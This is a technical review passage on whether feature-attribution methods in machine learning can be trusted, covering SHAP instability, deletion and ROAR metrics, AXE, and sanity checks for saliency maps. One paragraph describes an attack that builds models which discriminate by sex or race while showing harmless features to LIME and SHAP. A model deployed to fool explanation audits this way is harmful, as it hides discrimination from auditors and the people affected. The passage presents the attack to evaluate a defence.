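Methods that work differently can also mislead a user in the same way. Suppose a clinic has one thermometer whose reading of a patient is partly affected by the room's temperature, and another that measures only the room. A good model for detecting fever would subtract some of the second reading from the first. The room's temperature is unrelated to who has a fever, but it helps the model correct the error in the patient's reading. Such a feature is called a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all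 give importance to suppressors. These scores are reasonable as a description of what the model used, but a doctor would be wrong to take them as evidence that warm rooms go with fever, no matter how many methods agreed.

Engineers can also make methods agree by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something to control during training. This may give users more consistent explanations, but it isn't evidence that the methods are correct, because the consistency comes from changing the model.

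### What a score cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues instead ask whether attribution scores can be used to answer a user's question about the model. The question must have a yes-or-no answer, and the user treats the scores as evidence for one answer or the other, as in a statistical hypothesis test.

We can compare the loan applicant, who has savings of 35, with the average customer who repaid, who had savings of 60. She wants to know whether saving a little more would raise her score. The table shows two models her bank might be using. Both add the points for savings to the points for everything else on the form, and they differ only in the points they give for savings.

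| Savings | Points in model A | Points in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (the applicant) | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 24 | 15 |
| 45 | 28 | 10 |
| 55 | 36 | 30 |
| 60 (the baseline) | 40 | 40 |

If her savings rise to 40, she gains 4 points in model A and loses 5 in model B. So the right answer is yes for A and no for B.

Now suppose she sees scores from a method that is both complete and linear, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Because the points add up, linearity means that the score for savings depends only on the savings column. Completeness then makes it equal to the value for 35 minus the value for 60, which is 20 − 40 = −20 for both models. Her other scores are also the same for both models, so she can't tell from the explanation which one the bank is using.

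She may still have a rule for reading the scores. Let p be the probability that she answers yes when she sees this explanation. (If her rule involves no chance, p is 0 or 1.) The sensitivity of a rule is its probability of answering yes when yes is correct, for whichever model makes that probability lowest. Its specificity is the probability of answering no when no is correct, again in the worst case. Model A means that her sensitivity can't exceed p, and model B means that her specificity can't exceed 1 − p. Therefore:

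specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the explanation and answered yes with probability p would have a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. So no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The general proof works the same way. It requires a question about how the model behaves close to the input, a baseline at least partly outside that region, and a class of models rich enough that behaviour inside the region doesn't determine behaviour outside it. Functions made of a few straight pieces are rich enough, and neural networks can easily represent them. The proof takes two models that behave in opposite ways near the input and changes them outside that region until their scores match. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the argument to recourse, which means finding a change that would get a rejected applicant accepted, and to detecting whether a model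 responds to a feature it should ignore.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still do better than guessing on some models. A bank that never lets extra savings lower a score, for example, has already ruled out model B. But the failures also occur outside contrived pairs. For one simple class of models, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also tested methods on eight datasets, plotting how often each method correctly answered yes against how often it wrongly did so. The curves for complete and linear methods often ran close to the diagonal, where guessing would fall. They published the results only as curves, so any advantage over guessing is hard to quantify.

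The theorem doesn't apply in some cases. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover a feature's weight by dividing its attribution score by the feature's distance from the baseline. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. For savings, the gradient is 0.8 in model A and −1 in model B, which correctly describes the effect of small changes. It is less useful for large changes. In model B, increasing savings by 20 would raise the model's output by 10 points even though the gradient is negative.

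Choosing a method that lacks one of the two properties isn't enough. Leave-one-out scores aren't complete in general, but they also come to −20 for both models. So do LIME's scores if LIME has no penalty for complexity and replaces absent features with their baseline values. If the question is instead how many points she loses by having savings of 35 rather than 60, −20 is a good answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. Here, running the model once with savings of 40 would be enough. Questions that cover more features or a wider range of values need more runs, and one of their estimates is about 20,000. That many runs would take little compute for a credit model but could take a great deal for a large language model. The edited inputs also have to be realistic.

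### When retraining changes the ranking

Suppose the bank has chosen a question and a method. It retrains its model on the same data with a different random seed, and the method now ranks a different feature as most important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that this is sometimes unavoidable when features are correlated.

They mostly study global rankings, which order features by the average size of their SHAP scores over many people. They want a ranking to have three properties.

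- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores, which concerns their total.)

To prove this, suppose one version of the credit model gives income a higher score than the debt-to-income ratio, and another version does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of the two inputs first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second version, so the ranking isn't faithful to that version. If the ratio comes first instead, a stable ranking isn't faithful to the first version.

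The key assumption is that two such versions exist, which the paper calls the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses contradict one another. Caraker and colleagues give a good reason to expect it when two features play interchangeable roles in the data. If you swap the two inputs in any trained model, the new model predicts just as well on average, but the two features' scores are swapped. A training procedure with no built-in preference between the features is as likely to produce one model as the other.

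Feature rankings are unstable when features are both correlated and similar in importance. On data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age was about three times as important.

The main experiments used XGBoost, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If two features carry similar information, the one an early tree uses will capture most of the signal they share, so later trees are less likely to use the other. Caraker and colleagues calculate that, at correlation ρ, the first feature should be used 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the second, or about 5.3 times as often at a correlation of 0.9. The measured ratio was smaller, between 1.3 and 2.5 depending on tree depth, so the formula overestimates the effect. Random forests train their trees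 independently, which should spread the credit more evenly.

In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance flipped 48% of the time across 50 retrained models. Some of the instability on this dataset arose because the experiment changed the test patients as well as the seed. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test patients fixed, the number of unstable pairs of measurements fell from 162 to 102, out of 435.

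They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each with different seeds. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

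One unstable pair is enough to count a whole dataset as unstable, so these percentages don't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is around 10%. But the figure can also be too high. They calculate that a pair that truly flips 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If the pairs were independent, a dataset with 20 of them would have about a 79% chance of being counted as unstable. Datasets with more features have more pairs, so chance crossings could account for some of the rise to 93%.

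The problem affects neural networks as well as trees. On the breast cancer data, 87% of pairs were unstable across 20 retrained neural networks. To see how much of that came from the sampling in Kernel SHAP, Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed network 20 times, and only 11% of pairs were unstable. *Signal or noise?* found similar instability in networks that read electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. For recognising a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on only a few parts of the trace, the correlation was 0.57.

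Explanations of individual decisions can change with the model too. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants whose loans were denied, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used.

### Does averaging explain the model in use?

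The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to retrain the model many times and average the scores. For M models, the score of feature j becomes

average score of j = (1/M) × (score of j in model 1 + … + score of j in model M)

They call this DASH. If two features really are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value, and the method reports a tie. The ranking therefore gives up completeness to become stable. If one feature is slightly more important on average, enough models will eventually show it. To get the order right 95% of the time, one needs roughly

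M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average gap between the two scores and σ is how much that gap varies from one model to the next (its standard deviation). With a finite number of models, the averages will almost never be exactly equal, so the user also needs a statistical test to decide when to call a tie.

Close pairs can require averaging many models. For the perimeter and area of tumour cells, the flip rate was still 30% after averaging 25 models. It fell to zero at 50, but the team had trained only 50 models for this test, so every average of 50 was probably the same. Their formula gives about 120 as the number needed. Retraining a small tree model 120 times is practical, but few people could do that with a large language model.

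Even a perfectly stable average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas a bank makes its decisions with one model. Suppose that model relies heavily on income and barely uses the debt-to-income ratio, while half of its retrained versions do the reverse. The average would rank the two features equally. If the bank told an applicant that both had counted equally against her, its explanation would be based partly on models that weren't used to assess her application. Caraker and colleagues suggest that lenders could report such features as joint reasons for a refusal, but that seems hard to reconcile with the CFPB commentary if the model in use hardly relied on one of them.

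Caraker and colleagues note that their theorem concerns the whole set of possible models, and that a single fixed model can have a perfectly reproducible ranking. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP scores with a warning about instability. There are m! possible orders for m interchangeable features. Averaging discards the deployed model's order, which an engineer looking for a fault may need to know.

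Their claim about discrimination audits needs the same qualification. They say that checking whether a model relies on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, is a coin flip when the postcode is correlated with an equally useful feature. That is true if the auditor retrains the model and inspects the new version. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same method and settings should get the same ranking. If a retrained version relies less on the postcode, the two models differ, and only the deployed one is making decisions about people.

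The average is better suited to questions about the data. If perimeter and area swap places in the ranking whenever a medical researcher retrains her model, she shouldn't publish a finding that one matters more than the other. A bank can also retrain its model five times to check whether the main reason it gives customers might change at the next update, though this won't explain a decision that the original model made.

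## Can deleting inputs show that an attribution is right?

The most common check on an attribution is to delete the features with the highest scores and see how far the output falls. Anyone who can run the model can do this without already knowing the correct attribution.

Deleting features one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and plotting the output after each step gives a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order. With a good ranking, the deletion curve should fall early and the insertion curve should rise early. Two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, turn the curves into single numbers. For an input with n features:

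comprehensiveness = average over l = 0, 1, …, n of [ f(x) − f(x without its top l features) ]

sufficiency = average over l = 0, 1, …, n of [ f(x) − f(only the top l features of x) ]

Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls as features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures the remaining gap between the output and its original value as features are added back, so lower is better, even though the name suggests the opposite.

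Suppose a classifier gives the review "slow dull film" a 0.9 probability of being negative, and gives an empty text 0.5. Ranking A puts "dull" first, then "slow", then "film", and ranking B is the reverse. The table shows the model's output at each step.

| Words deleted or inserted | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
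| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For ranking A, the output falls by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.25. The same calculation on the insertion curve gives a sufficiency of 0.125. Ranking B has a comprehensiveness of 0.125 and a sufficiency of 0.25, which is worse on both measures.

The curves measure the effect of removing words in combination, so they capture some of the redundancy that leave-one-out scores miss, as when a review calls a film both dull and boring.

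### Missing information or a strange input?

The main objection is that a photograph with most of its pixels painted over, or a sentence with half its words missing, is unlike the data the model was trained on. The output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the deleted features mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A standard image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

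A poor attribution can therefore score well just because its deletions produce odder inputs. The three main ways to reduce this problem are retraining the model on the damaged inputs, filling the gaps more naturally, and using a model trained from the start to handle inputs with gaps.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues use a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They score the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10% with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the result, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. The better the attribution, the more accuracy should fall.

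Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse, although both had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad didn't help either. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since testing 18 methods on three datasets meant training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

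More seriously, ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution explained. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR is a better test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than of whether it finds the features a particular model used.

Hooker and colleagues' demonstration illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining (ROAR), accuracy held until the informative features began to go, which they took as evidence for retraining. But their formula adds a shared source of noise to all 16 features. A linear model trained on such data will normally use the 12 uninformative features to cancel noise in the other four,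 which makes them suppressors, like the thermometer that measures only the room. The original model did depend on them, and the test without retraining correctly detected this. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so ROAR correctly showed that the other 12 carry no information about the answer, even though the original model used them.

Retrained networks can also learn from the deletions themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, deleted 70% of the pixels in small photographs in two ways. One removed a central circle, and the other removed the centre plus a small patch at the edge, whose position depended on what the picture showed. Both removed the informative middle, but accuracy after retraining was 0.66 with the first and 0.88 with the second, because the second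 network had learned to use the patch's position.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more systematic problem. They start with an example in which a label always equals the first of two coin flips. Half of the models rely on the first flip and half on the second, and an attribution correctly identifies which flip each model relies on. Deleting that flip and retraining makes the label unpredictable only half the time. A rule that always deletes the first flip contains no information about any model, but it gets a better ROAR score than the correct attribution because the retrained model can never predict the label.

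The same thing happens with photographs. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before using them to delete pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion rates. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant designed to stop the shape of the deleted area from revealing the class.

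This is probably because neighbouring pixels are redundant, so deleting a solid block destroys more information than deleting scattered dots. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after random deletion of half the pixels, but 28% after deletion of a random rectangle covering the same area. This may also explain part of the original ranking, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a sign of the bias, when smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two other methods whose maps were smoother.

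### Filling the gaps, or training for them

Another reply is to keep the original model and make the edited inputs more natural. For text, a second language model can suggest a replacement for each deleted word. This takes extra computation, and the result depends on what the second model suggests. If it replaces "dull" with "boring" because the rest of the review is hostile, the output will hardly change and "dull" will appear unimportant. A less predictable substitute can itself change the output, as "practice is fun but brief" did in Lu's experiment.

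The third option is to train the model on inputs with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The model learns by restoring masked (hidden) tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from almost none to all during training, so a masked token is a familiar input.

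One proposal sets two conditions for a faithful attribution, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how much altering the input will change the output. Validity means that the model's training covered the kind of altered input used in the test. Masking a word in Steerling-8B's input meets the validity condition because the model was trained on masked text, but deleting pixels from an image doesn't meet it for an ordinary classifier, which wasn't trained on such images.

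However, validity doesn't guarantee that the scores agree with the test. Steerling-8B's score for a token is the change in output when that token alone is masked, so the scores agree by definition when the test masks one token, but they may not when it masks a group. In the OR version of the fraud system, each fact has a leave-one-out score of 0, but removing both cancels the flag. A mask also stands for an unknown word rather than no word. A model trained to guess hidden words will partly reconstruct "dull" from its context, so the score measures only what the word adds beyond that guess.

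This approach doesn't help an auditor whose model was trained in the ordinary way. It may also make a model less capable, though it is hard to say by how much. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models, but those were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### Building a method to win the test

Even if the deletions were perfectly natural, a high score could mean only that the method was designed around the test. Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that some methods get a top score by definition. Leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it alone, gets a perfect rank correlation of 1 on a metric that compares a method's scores with those same effects.

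Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to optimise, because a 19-word sentence has more than 10¹⁷ possible rankings of its words. Zhou and Shah search directly for a good ranking by building it one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They tried this with a standard sentiment classifier on film reviews averaging 19 words.

| Ranking method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
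|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per review, slightly less than LIME. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts these metrics as the measure of quality would use any method other than the search.

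Checks found few signs that the search exploits quirks of the metric it optimises. The search also came first on a metric it hadn't optimised, the share of words one must delete to change the model's decision (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME). When the labels were randomised and a single word was inserted to give each label away, the search always found that word, as did LIME and leave-one-out. It did less well when the giveaway was a set of small substitutions, such as "a" in reviews with one label and "the" in reviews with the other. In that test, 60% of its top words were correct, against 65% for SHAP.

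So optimising the metric didn't ruin the explanations, but it does change what a good score means. Direct search looks for the order of deleting words that moves the output fastest, and a method that scores well gives nearly the same order. A user may want to know something else, such as how much credit each word deserves.

### Keeping more of the text

Some newer metrics use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, for example, treat each score as a probability. Soft-NS, the sufficiency version, keeps a word with a score of 0.9 nine times out of ten and blanks it otherwise, then measures how close the output stays to the original. Soft-NC, the comprehensiveness version, blanks the same word nine times out of ten and measures how far the output moves from the original.

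Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can do well on Soft-NS by giving high scores to everything, because the model then sees more of the text. On film reviews read by Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients, an established attribution method, kept 18. The random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, where higher is better, and Integrated Gradients got 0.089.

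Their correction makes every method keep the same expected number of words. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that they average a target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₙ^α) / n = π

For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. This keeps the order the same but lowers the expected number of words kept from 1.5 to 1.07. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

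After the correction, random scores came last on average for sufficiency, as they should. But for comprehensiveness on Llama, random scores still averaged 0.779, slightly above raw attention at 0.768 and well below Huang and Chan's own gradient-based method at 0.919. Most methods beat random only when more than about half of the words remained. This might be because the model needs a lot of context before any word is useful, or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order, but Huang and Chan can't tell which. The correction also doesn't resolve the first objection, since a blanked word is still an unusual input.

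### Testing the metrics

Feeding random scores to a metric is an easy way to find such faults. Zhou and Shah did this with a metric that checks whether the output rises steadily as words are inserted. Random rankings scored best, and the researchers traced this to a flaw in the metric.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrow the ideas of reliability and validity from psychological testing, where researchers also lack known correct answers. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. To assess reliability, they rank the attribution methods separately on each image, then calculate how closely the rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. If the ranking changes from image to image, an engineer can't use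 it to choose a method for the next image.

A reliable metric can still be invalid. ROAR gave blurry maps better scores on all three datasets that Song and colleagues tried, so agreement between images wouldn't reveal this bias.

Testing validity requires a case where the right answer is known. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of particular colours. They ranked attribution methods by how well each picked out the pixels the network counts, then ranked them again using insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N deletes sets of features and checks whether the sum of their attribution scores tracks the change in output. They ran the comparison on two versions of the network. In one, an unfamiliar colour produced unpredictable outputs, as it might in a trained network, and in the other it had no effect. The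 table shows the rank correlation between each metric's ranking and the ranking based on the known answer.

| Metric | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network | Unfamiliar colours have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the disturbance, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the true ranking. All three metrics improved without the disturbance, and nothing else about the network had changed, so this directly supports the out-of-distribution objection. Insertion still reached only 0.42. Part of the remaining gap may come from how Zhang and colleagues defined the true ranking, which depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas insertion and deletion use only their order. These results come from one artificial network, so the exact figures may not hold for others, but they are a reason not to choose a method on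 its insertion score alone.

### A check without deletions

AXE, a metric from Rawal and colleagues, uses real examples instead of altered inputs. It tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For a loan applicant, it works as follows.

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k applicants in the dataset who are most similar to her on those features, ignoring everything else.
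3. Predict the model's decision about her from its decisions about them.

AXE's score is the share of applicants for whom the prediction is correct. If a model decides on income alone, people with similar incomes will get the same decision, so an explanation that names income will score well. An explanation that names an unrelated feature will score worse, because people who are similar in that feature can get different decisions.

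The best evidence for AXE comes from models built to fool explanation methods. Rawal and colleagues used an existing attack to create models that decide by sex or race on real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. LIME and SHAP then rank a harmless feature as most important. In all ten cases tested, AXE scored explanations that named the sex or race column higher than those that named the harmless one. Of two metrics that work by altering inputs, one failed in three cases and the other in seven. That makes sense, because those metrics also query the model on artificial inputs.

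Because AXE uses real examples, it can give a high score to an explanation that names the wrong feature. Suppose a model approves the half of applicants with the highest incomes and ignores savings, but income and savings are both high or both low for 90% of applicants. An explanation that wrongly names savings would still predict about 90% of the decisions. If the two features always matched, it would score as well as the correct explanation. Changing an applicant's savings and running the model again would show that savings don't affect the decision, but AXE doesn't do this. The problem doesn't arise in the example Rawal and colleagues use to illustrate AXE, because the features the model uses there are unrelated to the ones it ignores.

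AXE can mislead in other cases too. If a system flags a payment when exactly one of two facts is true, and the facts are independent and each true half the time, neither fact alone predicts the flag, so AXE with n = 1 would treat both as useless. If a model approves 95% of applicants, predictions based on an irrelevant feature will still be right about 95% of the time. The user also has to exclude each applicant from that applicant's own neighbours, a step that Rawal and colleagues don't spell out in their algorithm. Otherwise, with k = 1 and no two applicants alike, every explanation gets a perfect score.

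AXE is therefore better at catching an explanation that names an irrelevant feature than one that names a close substitute for the feature the model used. For example, a lender whose model used race could name postcode instead. If the two are closely correlated, AXE would score that explanation almost as highly as the true one.

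## Do the scores reflect what the model learned or how the input looks?

A heat map that traces the outline of a bird is not proof that an image classifier recognised the bird. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, traces the same outline without using a model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some attribution maps closely resembled an edge detector's output. They proposed two checks of whether a map depends on the model.

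The first check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. The second trains another network on the same images with their labels shuffled, until it has memorised more than 95% of them. After either change, the researcher recomputes the map for the same image. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the original network learned. For example, if a map stays the same after a network is trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses, it can't show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

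The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both checks. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, which makes its maps look much cleaner. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

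When the researchers kept the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The gradient multiplied by the input behaved the same way. Both methods normally give black pixels a score of zero, so if the image is a white digit on a black background, only the digit can receive a nonzero score, and any network's map will look like the digit.

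### What a pass or a fail can show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that correct maps for a trained network and a random one can look the same. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a correct map for the trained network should highlight it, and a correct map for the random network may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided backpropagation map covered both photographs for an untrained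 network but only the espresso for the trained one.

So guided backpropagation does depend on the model, at least on these tasks. The evidence is mostly example maps, and on ordinary photographs, such as one of a bird, the method still produces much the same map for a trained network as for a random one. But failing the check on one kind of image doesn't rule a method out for every other kind.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that the check is also a poor way to rank methods. Researchers often measure the change with a similarity index that is close to zero when two maps are uncorrelated. Two maps of random noise are uncorrelated, so noise gets nearly the best possible result. This gives noisy methods an advantage, and plain gradients in deep networks are very noisy.

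Randomising the upper layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photograph, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, so a correct map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, its outputs still correlated with the original ones, so a correct map should stay similar too.

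The six researchers also tested the methods on 1,000 photographs by replacing the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than both in the randomisation check. This result supports the researchers' advice to use randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the model affects the map at all. It doesn't show that guided backpropagation is right, because five of the six had helped to develop LRP and deletion tests also have faults.

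Even then, a method that passes can still give wrong scores. Imagine one that computes the correct scores for a loan applicant and then reverses their signs. Scrambling the model's weights would change its scores just as much as the correct ones. The check can expose a method that ignores the model, but not one that describes the model wrongly. Researchers sometimes conclude more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps highlight what the model really uses.

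### Watermarks on cats and dogs

One well-known case suggests that attribution maps can reveal what a model learned. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that was good at recognising horses. For some pictures, its LRP map concentrated on a small source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had one. When the team cut out the tag, the "horse" decision weakened, and when they added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from car to horse. A second classifier's map highlighted the horse and rider instead, and cutting out the tag hardly changed that classifier's output.

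In *Feature salience*, Benedict Clark and colleagues tested whether maps highlight such marks because the model has learned to use them. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the mark was a clue to the label. In the second, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. The team trained small convolutional networks on each version, then computed attribution maps for every test picture with and without the watermark.

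They measured how strongly each map emphasised the watermark by dividing the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture, ignoring signs. A ratio of 1 means no special emphasis. The table shows each method's average ratio for watermarked pictures of cats. Deconvolution is an older relative of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. The two versions of LRP treat negative contributions differently.

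| Method | Trained with watermark mostly on dogs | Trained with watermark on half of each | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector (no model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in emphasis (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%. When the comparison also included the networks trained without watermarks, training explained 8% to 31%. But those networks' maps emphasised the watermark most, the opposite of what we would expect if the scores mainly reflected a learned link between watermarks and dogs.

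The edge detector gave similar results without using a network. Its emphasis on the area was 1.79 for cat pictures with the watermark and 1.07 for the same pictures without it. The watermark's presence explained 39% of the variation in this emphasis, and 51% when the team used raw pixel brightness as the map. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly follow visible properties of the test picture, such as brightness and edges, and depend little on what the network learned.

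They then reversed the colour coding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the area's score instead of raising it. The same was true of Integrated Gradients for the networks trained with watermarks.

The zero baseline probably explains much of this. Zero is black under the usual coding, which puts a bright watermark far from the baseline, but white under the reversed coding, which puts it close. A method that multiplies by the distance from the baseline will therefore give different scores under the two codings, even if the network treats the picture the same way. For these methods, part of the emphasis on the watermark comes from comparing every picture with a black one. With deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark raised the score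 under both codings, so they seem to respond more to edges.

A second experiment varied the overall brightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In one version of the data, darkening was a clue to animals and brightening was an equally good clue to vehicles. If the scores reflected how informative brightness was, both changes should have raised the lightness channel's share of the score. For every method except deconvolution, brightening raised that share and darkening lowered it, no matter how the team had trained the network.

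### Did the watermark change the output?

A bright watermark may also affect the network's output, so these results don't show that the scores were wrong. The next table shows how well the networks separated dogs from cats, measured by AUROC, the percentage of dog-and-cat pairs in which the network gave the dog picture the higher "dog" score.

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
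|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean pictures but 84.7 when most of the dogs had the mark. The photographs were otherwise the same, so the watermark must have changed some of the outputs. The drop was smaller when half the dogs and half the cats had the mark, which suggests that it tended to push the output towards "cat", although these networks varied by several points. A map that gives the watermark a high score could therefore be correct for these networks, even though they had no chance to learn what the mark meant. A network may respond to bright shapes with sharp edges, and a map that highlights them would then describe it accurately.

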